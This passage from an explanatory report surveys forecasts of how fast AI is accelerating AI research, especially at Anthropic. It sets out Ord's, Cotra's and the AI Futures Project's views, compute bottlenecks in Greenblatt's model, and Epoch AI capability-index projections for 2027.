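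### What forecasters expect now

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, as added compute contributes less to it. He says a new method of scaling could change this. He leaves open whether AI doing research will offset the slowdown, and whether a fall in investment will make it worse.

METR "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further gains at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it has low confidence in this finding. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check which ones METR considered. A year is also too short to test Greenblatt's and Epoch AI's concerns about the chip supply, which mostly apply to the end of the decade.

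Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more dramatic conclusion from METR's report, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

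A simple calculation shows how compounding could lead there so quickly. Suppose Anthropic made two years of normal progress in the past year, and its pace doubles after every further two years' worth. The next two years' worth of progress would take six months, the two after that three months, then six weeks, and so on, and the whole series would add up to 12 months.

The main obstacle to faster progress is compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model of research, if research compute grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling the pace within six months requires 2.4 times as much research labour. The next doubling, in three months, requires 2.9 times as much again, and later ones approach 3.5 times. AI agents might supply that labour for a while, but they would compete with the experiments for compute. Tadepalli argues that research compute explains much of Anthropic's speedup, which would make this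 obstacle more serious. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup. If so, limits on chips, whether from factories or regulation, would slow research more than METR's 80% suggests.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a position between Ord and Cotra. It models when AI will be able to take over coding from people and how much that will speed up research. One of its forecasters initially assumed that time horizons would double every 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend, partly because cheap RL scaling might have temporarily raised the pace. He also lengthened his forecast because long training tasks are hard to build. In April 2026 the group put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The forecaster had also estimated that AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only 1.1, which now looks low, at least for Anthropic.

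These forecasts should be easier to tell apart by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's trend puts the best ECI score at about 170 at the end of 2026. Another year of growth at 14 points a year would bring it to 184, while a return to the old rate of six points a year would bring it to 176. If the pace of progress doubled across the industry, the score would reach 198.
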